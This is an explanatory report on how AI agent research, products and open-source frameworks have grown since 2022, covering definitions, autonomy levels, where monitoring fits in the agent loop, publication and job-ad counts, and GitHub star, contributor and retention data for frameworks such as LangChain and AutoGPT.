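# The growth of AI agent research since 2022 and what the spread of agent frameworks means for oversight

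## What AI agents and agent frameworks are

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, other software carries them out, and the results shape the model's next choice. People use agents to repair code, shop online and operate a computer through its windows and buttons. An agent framework is a software library that supplies ready-made parts for building agents and connecting them to tools and to each other. Agent research, agent products and frameworks have all multiplied since late 2022. A working system now often combines a model from one company, a framework from a second and tools from several more, and none of these companies sees the whole system. Anyone overseeing such a system first has to know what its parts are and who controls each one.

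There is no generally accepted definition of "AI agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's description of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's wording is easier to check because it describes a mechanism that an engineer can look for in the code, while OpenAI's describes a service to the user.

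### From text to action

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this as $y = LM(c)$, where $c$ is the context, meaning everything the model receives, and $y$ is its output. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that the model keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. If a user asks such a model to delete a file, it returns a sentence about deleting it, or perhaps a command that would do so, but it doesn't delete the file.

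To get an agent, a programmer writes ordinary code around the model. That code reads the model's output, carries out any action it finds there, and calls the model again with the result. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out a notation for this loop which, lightly adapted, takes three lines:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$$o_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(a_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1})$$

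At step $t$, the model picks an action $a_t$ based on the context $c_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each possible action. The environment, such as a website, file system or database, returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. The surrounding code adds the action and observation to the context and starts the next step. The loop ends when the model picks a "finished" action or the code reaches its step limit.

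In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model had three actions for answering questions using Wikipedia. It could search for a page and receive the first five sentences, look up a phrase and receive the next sentence that contained it, or finish with an answer. The model could also produce "thoughts", sentences of reasoning that count as actions in the notation. A thought changes only the context, so it brings back no observation.

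The third line is a simplification. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a long task produces more than that, so the surrounding code has to drop or summarise older material. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, warns that this compression can make an agent's history hard to audit. Someone who reads only the final context may miss what the code removed. The trace is the full recorded sequence of messages, model calls, tool calls and results, and it exists only if someone arranged to save it.

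A program can use a language model without being an agent. For example, a pipeline might always retrieve a document, have the model summarize it, and then format the summary, in an order the developer fixed. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) excludes such pipelines because no observation can change the next step. It requires four things of a system: a loop that responds to observations, tools that can alter the environment as well as read it, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates, such as a cap on tool calls. The last requirement is more a standard of sound engineering than part of what "agent" ordinarily means, since a program without such a control can still act, only less safely. Liu notes that many production systems put agents inside a fixed outer pipeline. A reviewer can see the order of a pipeline's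 steps in its code before it runs, whereas the order of an agent's steps is decided during the run.

### Where the present meaning came from

Computer scientists have used "agent" since the 1970s without settling on one meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook applies the word to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that includes thermostats. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, an agent is a function from observations to actions. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings joked in 1995 that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) repeats the remark, with some justification.

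The present meaning took shape in October 2022, when the ReAct paper and the first version of the LangChain library both appeared. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples and let it alternate between reasoning and acting. Its success rates on a text-based household game and a simulated online shop were 34 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of systems trained specially for the tasks. It did slightly worse on multi-step Wikipedia questions, answering 27.4% correctly, against 29.4% for a model that reasoned without acting. The acting model invented fewer facts but made more reasoning errors, and it often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

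*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) cast doubt on the explanation for ReAct's gains. It traced them to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, and found no benefit from interleaving thought with action in itself. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but not to the loop, which later agents kept.

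LangChain made the pattern available to programmers who had not read the paper. Harrison Chase published the library as a side project about a month before ChatGPT appeared, as he recalls in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). Six months after the library's release, LangChain's *announcing our 10m seed round led by benchmark* listed ReAct among the background papers and described agents as "dynamic chains", sequences whose steps a language model determines as they run.

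### Model, scaffold, framework, product, protocol

In everyday usage, the word "agent" covers several layers without distinguishing them. One layer is the model, such as Anthropic's language model Claude. The scaffold is all the code and prompts around a model that turn it into an agent. It can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the scaffold of mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, is 100 lines of Python. Many engineers now use "harness" to mean much the same thing. Some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles beforehand, such as the standing instructions and the list of tools, and "harness" for the program that then runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason to drop that distinction. The running program keeps rebuilding the instructions and the tool list, so assembly continues during the run.

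*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines frameworks as toolkits and libraries that provide standardised components, abstractions and orchestration mechanisms. Orchestration means the rules or model decisions that determine which agent or tool acts next. Developers at first built each agent by hand, and frameworks such as LangChain spared them from writing the same foundations again. A framework does nothing until someone builds an agent with it, and developers can also build agents without one. *Harness Engineering* covers the source code of eleven coding agents, none of which uses LangChain's libraries in its running code.

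The boundaries between frameworks and related tools are not firm. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Chase (2025) separates frameworks from runtimes, which keep a long task going through interruptions, and from harnesses, which come with prompts and tools already in place. But he acknowledges that LangGraph, one of his own company's packages, is both a runtime and a framework. He also reports the complaint that poor abstractions in frameworks can hide the inner workings from the developers who rely on them, which bears directly on oversight.

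Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a finished product that combines a scaffold with a Claude model, so customers can use it without building anything. Products that use the same model in different scaffolds can behave quite differently. Liu cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop raised GPT-3.5's score on a set of programming tasks from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored when answering in a single pass. He also cites WildClawBench, a test in which changing only the scaffold, while keeping the tasks and files the same, can change the result on a task. Approval of a model is therefore weak evidence that an agent using it is safe.

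The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents discover and call tools, and is not part of any of these layers. It lets developers build tools and agents that work together without coordinating with each other.

In a multi-agent system, two or more agents exchange messages or share state while working. For example, a general chatbot might pass a user's medical question to a specialist medical agent and build its answer from the reply. The chatbot calls the medical agent much as it would call a tool. Unlike a tool, which is a function, the medical agent has its own model and scaffold and may call further agents. Hugging Face observes that the calling agent needs no information about how the other one works. This is convenient for the developer, but it also means that a record of the chatbot's run may contain the specialist's answer without the steps that led to it.

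### Which systems count, and how much they do alone

The loop is a low bar. A stricter one comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products. They decline to offer a new definition and instead require four properties, each with a working threshold:

- Autonomy: the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
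- Goal complexity: it breaks a high-level objective into smaller ones, and can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- Interaction with an environment: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as talk about them.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

A program that runs the loop for one narrow purpose is an agent by mechanism but falls outside the Index. Frameworks also fall outside it, because the Index admits only products that work with little configuration and no software-engineering skill. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes combining the two approaches by setting minimum requirements for the term and using a set of scales to describe systems that exceed them.

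Such a scale exists for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and carmakers use another for self-driving. Feng and co-authors illustrate all five levels with the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT.

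| Level | User's role | Who does what | The request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests queries and summarises |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore; the user comments but cannot take over |
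| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent picks sources and data, and asks for a password or a yes to the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything |

The model and tools are the same in every row, so autonomy is a design decision, and a product's level of autonomy can't be inferred from a high score on a capability test. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with many powerful tools has high agency, but little autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback.

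The levels describe the user's intended role, but users may not perform it. At level 4, a bored user can approve requests without reading them. Lassiter and Bent report a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, whether human or AI, so in a multi-agent system the user may be another agent and an approval step may not involve a person.

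### Monitoring and accountability

Oversight of an agent consists of monitoring and accountability. Monitoring means observing agents as they act, closely enough to detect trouble and intervene. Accountability means that an identifiable party has a duty to explain what an agent did and to answer for any harm it caused. Staufer and colleagues list monitoring and emergency stops under "autonomy & control", and the developer's legal identity, governance documents and contact channels under "company & accountability".

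During the run, a monitor has to see the action the model has proposed, the context that produced it, and the tools and permissions that determine how much damage the action could do. It also needs a way to stop the action. Which company wrote the tool hardly matters for this work. Preventive monitoring has to happen between the first and second lines of the loop, after the model has picked $a_t$ and before the environment receives it. Liu places permission rules and approval gates at this point. A monitor that reads logs afterwards can still halt the next step, but by then the payment has been sent or the file deleted.

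That question is central to accountability. An investigator needs to know who supplied the model, the scaffold and each tool, which versions were running, who configured them, and who the deployer was (the person or organisation that put the system to use). They also need the saved trace, including what the user asked for and approved. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, so the term raises the question of whom the agent acts for. The legal usage has its own problems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a British judge who complained in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'".

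Monitoring and accountability can each exist without the other. A company may watch its agent on a live screen and stop it within seconds, while nobody can say whether the company, the framework's maintainers or a tool's author must answer for what the agent had already done. Or a contract may clearly name the responsible party, but that party may have kept no trace that could explain what the agent did. A monitor needs the trace immediately and can discard it once the run ends safely, whereas an investigator may need it months later, complete and unaltered.

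## How fast agent research and agent products have grown

The number of scholarly papers that mention AI agents more than doubled in 2025. The number that introduce tests for agents nearly quadrupled between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Most of the widely used agent products were released in 2024 or 2025, or became agents in those years. The growth is real, but its size depends heavily on what people count and what they compare it with, and a change in vocabulary probably explains much of the increase in the most dramatic figures.

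### Papers that mention agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives the broadest count. Staufer and colleagues used Google Scholar's paper counts for "AI agent" or "agentic AI" and found more than twice as many papers from 2025 as from 2020 to 2024 combined. Google Scholar covers preprints and theses as well as journals, and it usually searches the full text, so a single passing mention can put a paper in the count. The Index's appendix on public interest details the method for estimating web searches for each product but doesn't give the Scholar query, so the paper count is hard to reproduce.

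A ratio of two to one against five earlier years implies very fast growth. If the number of papers $N$ had grown by the same factor $g$ every year, the ratio would be

$$\frac{N_{2025}}{N_{2020}+\dots+N_{2024}} = \frac{1}{g^{-1}+g^{-2}+g^{-3}+g^{-4}+g^{-5}}$$

This reaches 2 only when $g$ is about 3, meaning the number of papers tripled every year. The number of AI papers in general has grown much more slowly. Contaldi (2026) estimated that submissions to the AI category of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, grew by about 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025. With $g = 1.47$, the ratio is 0.55. So even if that rate had held since 2020, the general rise in AI papers would produce only about a quarter of the ratio that Staufer and colleagues found.

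### Papers that test agents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a statistical report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, 6.3% more than in 2023. The figures come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and cover every kind of AI, not only agents. The series ends in 2024, a year before the Scholar count.

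One count of agent papers extends to 2026 but covers only benchmarks, the standard tests researchers publish so that others can score their systems. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) collected 14,767 arXiv papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduce or update a benchmark for language models or systems built on them. A small classifier ranked each month's papers and passed on roughly the top 15%. A language model then screened the abstracts, read the full texts of those that remained, and labelled the kind of system each benchmark tests.

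Wang's label for agents covers systems that act through tools or on an environment, but not models that only submit code for the tester to run. This definition is close to the loop described in the previous section, and a count based on it should depend less on which terms are in fashion than a phrase search would. From January to August, the label applied to 152 papers in 2024, 428 in 2025 and 1,624 in 2026.

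All benchmark papers multiplied over the same period, from 1,683 to 5,734, so the share that test agents grew much less than the number:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1{,}624}{152}}_{10.7} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{5{,}734}{1{,}683}}_{3.41} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{28.3\%}{9.0\%}}_{3.14}$$

The number of agent benchmarks grew more than tenfold in two years, and their share of all benchmarks roughly tripled. The increase in number matters to anyone who has to keep up with the tests, but the increase in share is better evidence that researchers have turned towards agents, because it accounts for the growth in benchmark papers overall. The share rose from 9.0% to 13.0% between 2024 and 2025, then more than doubled in the following year.

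The labelling is the weak point, because Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 randomly chosen papers belonged in the collection but did not measure how often the model labelled the tested system correctly. The model also read each paper's own description of the system, so it may have mislabelled ordinary chatbots that papers call agents. Still, the increase between 2024 and 2026 remains even if up to 5% of each year's labels are wrong. A second label, for benchmarks in which the system receives feedback that depends on its own actions, rose almost in step with the first, from 9.5% to 28.2% of benchmarks. The same model assigned both labels, so this is only a partial check.

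### Growth inside narrow fields

Literature reviews are a slower but more careful way to count papers, because people read them and discard the ones that don't fit. For *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of agents that write software. They found no peer-reviewed ones from 2022, 11 from 2023, 42 from 2024 and 21 from the first half of 2025.

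Growth probably had not stopped, even though the last two numbers, 42 papers in a year and then 21 in half a year, show the same pace. The authors ran their database search in June 2025, and peer review delays publication by months. Their count of other material, such as blog posts, technical reports and preprints, rose from none in 2022 and 2023 to 6 in 2024 and 34 by September 2025. Eleven of those 34 were research articles, so part of the apparent slowdown may be work that was still waiting for peer review.

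*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how assistants, which developers usually design around one user, can involve other people. For example, a voice assistant may take a bystander's remark for an instruction, or an assistant with access to a mailbox may handle private facts about the people who wrote to its owner. The review includes ordinary conversational assistants as well as agents. It found 2 papers from 2023, 3 from 2024, 15 from 2025 and 38 from 2026 up to September.

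These fields began almost from nothing, so their growth rates mean little without a comparison. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide one for the early years in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of papers from 77 leading computer science conferences and pick out those about language models.

| What the authors counted | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
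|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers at 77 conferences | Xia and colleagues | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 | – | – |
| Agents that write code, peer-reviewed studies | Rasheed and colleagues | 0 | 11 | 42 | 21 (to June) | – |
| Agents that write code, other material | Rasheed and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 (to September) | – |
| Assistants that involve people besides the user | Chen and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 38 (to September) |
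| Benchmarks that test agents, January to August only | Wang | – | – | 152 | 428 | 1,624 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of studies of code-writing agents grew 3.8-fold, while the number of language-model papers grew 1.8-fold. There were only 11 agent studies in 2023, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change their growth rate.

### What else the counts pick up

The Scholar count understates the growth because it includes papers that use "agent" in older senses. A 2020 paper about a program that learned a video game by trial and error, for example, could easily call that program an AI agent. Such papers raise the total for 2020 to 2024 and so lower the ratio for 2025.

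Relabelling, by contrast, inflates the Scholar count. A team that described its system as a "tool-using language model" in 2023 might call the same design "agentic AI" in 2025, and a phrase search would count the later paper as new agent research even though the work had hardly changed. The two reviews and Wang's labels are less affected because they depend on what the systems do, and they also show steep growth. Relabelling therefore can't explain all of the growth, but it could account for a large part of the Scholar figure.

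The reviews also show that search terms are a poor way to identify the papers in a field. The database search by Rasheed and colleagues returned 1,874 records, of which only 33 survived screening. Many of the rejected records were duplicates or weren't about code generation, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often the word "agent" brought up irrelevant papers. The search also missed 41 qualifying papers, which the team found by following citations to and from the 33. Chen and colleagues kept 48 of 4,086 records, then found 10 more papers by other means.

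Much of the recent work has not been through peer review. Of the 58 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, 30 were arXiv preprints, and Wang's collection comes entirely from arXiv. By comparison, about a quarter of all AI publications in 2024 were on preprint servers and similar repositories, according to Stanford HAI. Some of this difference arises because the newest papers have not had time to appear at a conference. Still, the fastest-growing part of the literature has had the least peer review.

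Agents have begun to affect publication statistics. Contaldi had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 retrieve the data, run the analysis and write the first draft of his paper on arXiv submissions. Going from the first question to a complete draft took about 3.75 hours, and he estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. If papers become that much faster to produce, a rising number of them is weaker evidence that research effort is growing.

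So far, agents seem to have increased the number of papers mostly outside AI. Contaldi found that the number of papers with no computer science listing has been 17% above its earlier trend since December 2025, shortly after several companies released models designed for long autonomous tasks. Mathematics submissions in September 2026 were about double the number a year earlier. The number of papers in the AI category was not above its trend, although that trend was already steep. His argument rests on timing and on differences between fields, and he can't tell which papers an agent helped to write. Still, his findings are some evidence that machine-written papers did not create the growth in agent research counts up to September 2026.

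The counts above all end before 1 October 2026, when arXiv began accepting at most two new submissions a month from each submitter. arXiv said it was responding to an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Counts had not visibly fallen in the first three weeks of the cap, but later ones will need more careful interpretation.

### How much of the research concerns safety

None of these counts reliably measures the share of agent research that deals with safety or oversight. Wang sorts benchmarks into thirteen subject areas, which include cybersecurity but not safety. Cybersecurity grew from 3.0% of benchmark papers in early 2024 to 6.8% in 2026. But those figures include tests of models that aren't agents, and a cybersecurity benchmark may measure how well a system attacks others rather than how safely it behaves.

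The review by Chen and colleagues is closer in subject, because it included only papers that identified a risk to someone. About 80% of the 118 risks it catalogued were supported by a study's own evidence, such as an experiment or interviews, and the rest by conceptual argument. The rise from 2 papers to 38 shows that work on one group of harms is growing quickly, but not what share of agent research is about safety, because the review left out papers that weren't about risk. Measuring that share would require a sample of agent papers gathered without regard to safety, and people to judge each one by a published rule. Without that, these numbers don't show whether safety work is keeping pace with agent research or falling behind.

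### Products and business use

Agent products surged at about the same time as agent papers. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT, for instance, came out in 2022 but gained its agent functions later. Staufer and colleagues point out that some agents use models older than the agents themselves, and they distinguish a model's capability from the scaffolding that turns it into a product. Model release dates would therefore be a poor guide to when agents reached the public.

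The figure of 24 out of 30 describes the market at the end of 2025 and is weaker as a measure of growth. To enter the Index, a product had to be available at that date and meet a test of importance, such as a high volume of web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Agents that launched earlier and failed are absent, so the list leans towards recent releases. The previous edition covered 67 agents, but the two totals are not comparable because the criteria have since been narrowed. The selection started from 95 candidates, and a public directory consulted for the Index lists more than 600 systems as "agentic", so any estimate of how many agents exist depends on which list is used.

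The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

"At least experimenting" could describe a trial by one team, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations relied on agents in their daily work. A single figure also can't show growth. McKinsey has an interest in the result, because it advises companies on adopting AI. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the 2025 survey, warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

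Job advertisements provide a measure that does not depend on McKinsey. Stanford HAI reports figures from Lightcast, a company that analyses online vacancies, on the skills that employers in the United States asked for in 2024 and 2025. All the agent terms rose, but at wildly different rates:

| Term in the advertisement | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agentic AI" | 151 | 16,541 | about 110-fold |
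| "AI agents" | 1,310 | 15,217 | about 12-fold |
| "Multi-agent systems" | 1,635 | 5,461 | about 3.3-fold |

The employers, country and years are the same in each row, so the gap comes from the choice of phrase. "Agentic AI" was barely in use in 2024, and most of its 110-fold rise probably reflects recruiters adopting a new term. "Multi-agent systems" is an old technical term, so its growth is likely a better guide to demand, though only for one kind of agent work. Even the most fashionable phrase appeared in fewer than 2% of the roughly one million American AI vacancies in 2025.

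Job advertisements show what employers want, so they measure the use of agents only indirectly. A company can buy a finished coding agent without hiring anyone to build one, or advertise for agent developers and never put a system to use. Lightcast's category of "AI agent" skills is also broad, and includes ChatGPT and chatbots. In 2025, skills in that category appeared in 0.23% of all American job advertisements, while skills in AI ethics, governance and regulation appeared in 0.05%.

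## How open-source agent frameworks spread, and what their popularity measures

Open-source frameworks show how people build agents more directly than job advertisements do, because their developers work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and logs every change to it. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 agent frameworks there by October 2025. Popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to which frameworks people use. Better measures suggest that use is heavily concentrated around LangChain, but they cover only teams that use an open-source framework, and many companies write their own.

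### From LangChain to the model companies' kits

LangChain appeared in October 2022 and helped developers link model calls and tools into sequences. AutoGPT, which followed in March 2023, ran in a loop towards a goal by itself. In April 2023 it gained 111,967 stars, GitHub's public bookmarks for projects. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, attribute this surge largely to demonstrations on social media in which AutoGPT appeared to do research, write code and plan trips unaided. But AutoGPT tended to get stuck in loops that used up its users' credit with model providers, which may be why interest faded within months.

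Several frameworks that appeared in 2023 divide work among agents. MetaGPT (June) gives them the roles of a software company, AutoGen (August) has them solve a task by conversing, and CrewAI (October) assigns each one a role and a task. The LangChain team started LangGraph in August 2023 because, as Wang and colleagues explain, LangChain's original chains handled loops poorly.

The large AI companies then published their own kits. Hugging Face started smolagents in December 2024, OpenAI started its Agents SDK in March 2025, and Google started its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in April 2025. Each had between 14,000 and 21,000 stars after six months, while LangChain had about 30,000 at the same age. The companies' fame helped, but not enough for their kits to displace the older projects.

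By then Microsoft had two frameworks. AutoGen came from its research division, while Semantic Kernel, begun in February 2023, connected to company systems and offered a more stable base. Microsoft said in October 2025 that developers had asked for the strengths of both in one package, and on 1 October it released a preview of the merged Microsoft Agent Framework. Cloud Summit's *Microsoft Agent Framework* reports that the two older projects went into maintenance mode, which usually means fixes but no new features. Microsoft (2026) declared version 1.0 ready for production on 3 April 2026. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) reports that an extension for long-running agents reached general availability on 1 December.

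OpenAI has moved towards services that it runs itself. In October 2025 it launched a trial version of Agent Builder, in which users arranged an agent's steps as blocks on a canvas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026), OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close the tool on 30 November. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* confirms that the closure took effect. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presented a service that runs customers' agents on the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent.

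These services compete with LangChain, which now sells tools for testing, running and monitoring agents. Observer's *A.I. Agent Architect Harrison Chase Wants Companies to Own Their Intelligence* (2026) describes Chase's pitch as independence from any one model supplier. Investors seem to find it persuasive. They valued the company at $1.25 billion in late 2025, and *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) reports a valuation of $3 billion in November 2026.

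### What a star records

Zhang and colleagues collected the public history of 15 framework repositories (folders that hold a project's code and the record of its changes) up to March 2026. Their data cover 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and 86,241 commits (recorded changes). After removing accounts whose names looked automated, they counted 12,594 human contributors, each with at least one pull request or commit. A patch written by an AI agent still counts as human work if a person submitted it under an ordinary account name.

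The sample covers projects that were prominent in early 2026, so frameworks that failed early are mostly missing. This probably makes frameworks look more durable than they are. The sample also excludes commercial products, private repositories and anything hosted outside GitHub.

| Repository created | Framework | Maintainer | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
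| Oct 2022 | LangChain | LangChain | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| Feb 2023 | Langflow | Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 |
| Feb 2023 | Semantic Kernel | Microsoft | 27,437 | 618 | 22.5 |
| Mar 2023 | AutoGPT | Significant Gravitas | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 |
| Jun 2023 | MetaGPT | FoundationAgents | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |
| Aug 2023 | LangGraph | LangChain | 26,295 | 607 | 23.1 |
| Aug 2023 | AutoGen | Microsoft | 55,842 | 869 | 15.6 |
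| Oct 2023 | CrewAI | CrewAI | 46,105 | 645 | 14.0 |
| Jan 2024 | AgentScope | AgentScope | 18,027 | 145 | 8.0 |
| Jun 2024 | Pydantic AI | Pydantic | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |
| Aug 2024 | Mastra | Mastra | 21,931 | 484 | 22.1 |
| Dec 2024 | smolagents | Hugging Face | 25,940 | 395 | 15.2 |
| Mar 2025 | Agents SDK | OpenAI | 19,699 | 438 | 22.2 |
| Apr 2025 | ADK | Google | 18,460 | 621 | 33.6 |
| Apr 2025 | Agent Framework | Microsoft | 7,872 | 204 | 25.9 |

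AutoGPT and Langflow together hold 41% of all the stars. Users can give a star with one click, without installing anything, so a burst of publicity can produce many stars. Some stars are also fake. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found six million suspected fakes on GitHub between 2019 and 2024.

To look for unusual activity, they checked every star for three signals:

- The account was at most seven days old when it gave the star.
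- The profile was empty, with no name, biography, location, email address or website.
- The project received at least 50 stars within the same clock hour.

They flagged a star as anomalous if it showed two or more of these signals, since many honest users would show one. This flagged 27.7% of Langflow's stars, 16.8% of AutoGPT's and 5.9% of those for OpenAI's Agents SDK. They treat rates below 5% as background noise, and the other twelve projects were all below that level.

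A flag doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the count, and AutoGPT's figures show why. Of its 182,405 stars, 50,399 came from accounts with empty profiles and 110,803 arrived during burst hours. If these two signals had nothing to do with each other, the number of stars showing both would be

$$182{,}405 \times \frac{50{,}399}{182{,}405} \times \frac{110{,}803}{182{,}405} \approx 30{,}600$$

Zhang and colleagues flagged 30,655 of AutoGPT's stars. Empty accounts were no more common during bursts of new stars than chance would predict, though a campaign using throwaway accounts should have made them more common. Ordinary people rushing to look at a viral project would produce about the same number of flags.

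Langflow's pattern is harder to explain. Its busiest hour brought only 117 stars, compared with 1,231 for AutoGPT, but 27% of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old. For AutoGPT the share was under 3%. New accounts usually have empty profiles, because people rarely write a biography on the day they join, so the empty profiles add little evidence beyond the accounts' age. The high share of new accounts is still odd. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBM's purchase of DataStax, Langflow's parent company, may have drawn attention to the project, but leave open whether somebody also organised the stars. Langflow lets people build agents with little code, so it may also attract users who had no GitHub account before.

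### Contributors per thousand stars

Zhang and colleagues use contributor density to compare a project's visibility with the number of people who work on it. For a project with $C$ contributors and $S$ stars, the density is

$$D = 1{,}000 \times \frac{C}{S}$$

For the three projects with the most stars, this gives

$$D_{\text{LangChain}} = \frac{5{,}362}{130.0} \approx 41.2 \qquad D_{\text{AutoGPT}} = \frac{1{,}716}{182.4} \approx 9.4 \qquad D_{\text{Langflow}} = \frac{707}{146.7} \approx 4.8$$

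The paper's abstract puts AutoGPT below 9, but its tables work out to 9.4, a difference that doesn't affect the ranking. The anomalous stars don't explain the gap between frameworks, because deleting every flagged star would raise AutoGPT only to 11.3 and Langflow to 6.7.

Fixing a bug or adding a feature takes more effort than starring a project, so contributors are better evidence than stars that people work with a framework. However, density, the ratio of contributors to stars, can mislead because it falls whenever a project's stars increase faster than its contributors, even if nobody stops using it. Without the stars from April 2023, AutoGPT's density would be about 24, slightly above LangGraph's. That figure is too high, since some contributors presumably also arrived that month, but much of AutoGPT's low density comes from a single month of publicity.

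A count of dependent projects is a closer measure of actual use. Wang and colleagues recorded how many other repositories GitHub listed as using each framework in July 2025. LangChain had 272,000 and MetaGPT had 119, although MetaGPT had half as many stars as LangChain. Density puts these two in the right order but is a poor guide for other frameworks. AutoGen and CrewAI have nearly the same density, yet CrewAI had 17,200 dependent projects and AutoGen had only 3,900. The count of dependent projects also leaves out companies' private code and may include tutorial exercises that nobody runs.

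### Who stays, and who works on several frameworks

To study retention, Zhang and colleagues followed people who first contributed within 180 days of a repository's creation. They checked every 30 days, for up to 360 days, whether each person had contributed again. The measure is generous, because anyone who came back once counts as retained from then on. Even so, on average, more than half of the early contributors did not come back. Most of those who returned did so within 30 days, and the retention rate changed little after 90 days.

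AutoGPT had among the lowest retention, with about 30% of its early contributors returning by day 30 and still under 35% after a year. LangChain retained about 45% of a much larger group of 569. Microsoft's projects had the highest rates, at 69% for Agent Framework by day 150 and 68% for Semantic Kernel by day 360. However, 58% and 42% of their early contributors, respectively, appeared to be connected with Microsoft, so many were probably returning as part of their jobs. This kind of retention depends on the employer's plans, and Microsoft moved Semantic Kernel to maintenance mode despite its high retention.

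Only 1.2% of LangChain's early contributors showed a connection to the company behind it. Zhang and colleagues think many came back because their own products depended on the framework. This is plausible, but they would need to ask the contributors to confirm it. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

Only 590 people, fewer than 5% of all contributors, worked on more than one organisation's framework, and about 82.5% of them had worked on LangChain. LangChain's size alone doesn't account for this share. The project has 43% of all contributors, but if contributors were paired at random with contributors to other organisations' frameworks, only about 57% of the pairs would include a LangChain contributor.

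CrewAI's developers originally built it on LangChain's core, and Langflow uses LangChain components directly, so someone who fixes a problem in CrewAI or Langflow may end up changing LangChain too. Counting each framework separately therefore overstates how independent they are.

### How far a change by the maintainers would reach

Commit and dependency counts also point to concentration. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that LangChain accounts for over 14,000 of the 42,267 commits across eight major open-source projects. LangChain also has about eight times as many dependent projects as LangGraph, which ranks second and belongs to the same company.

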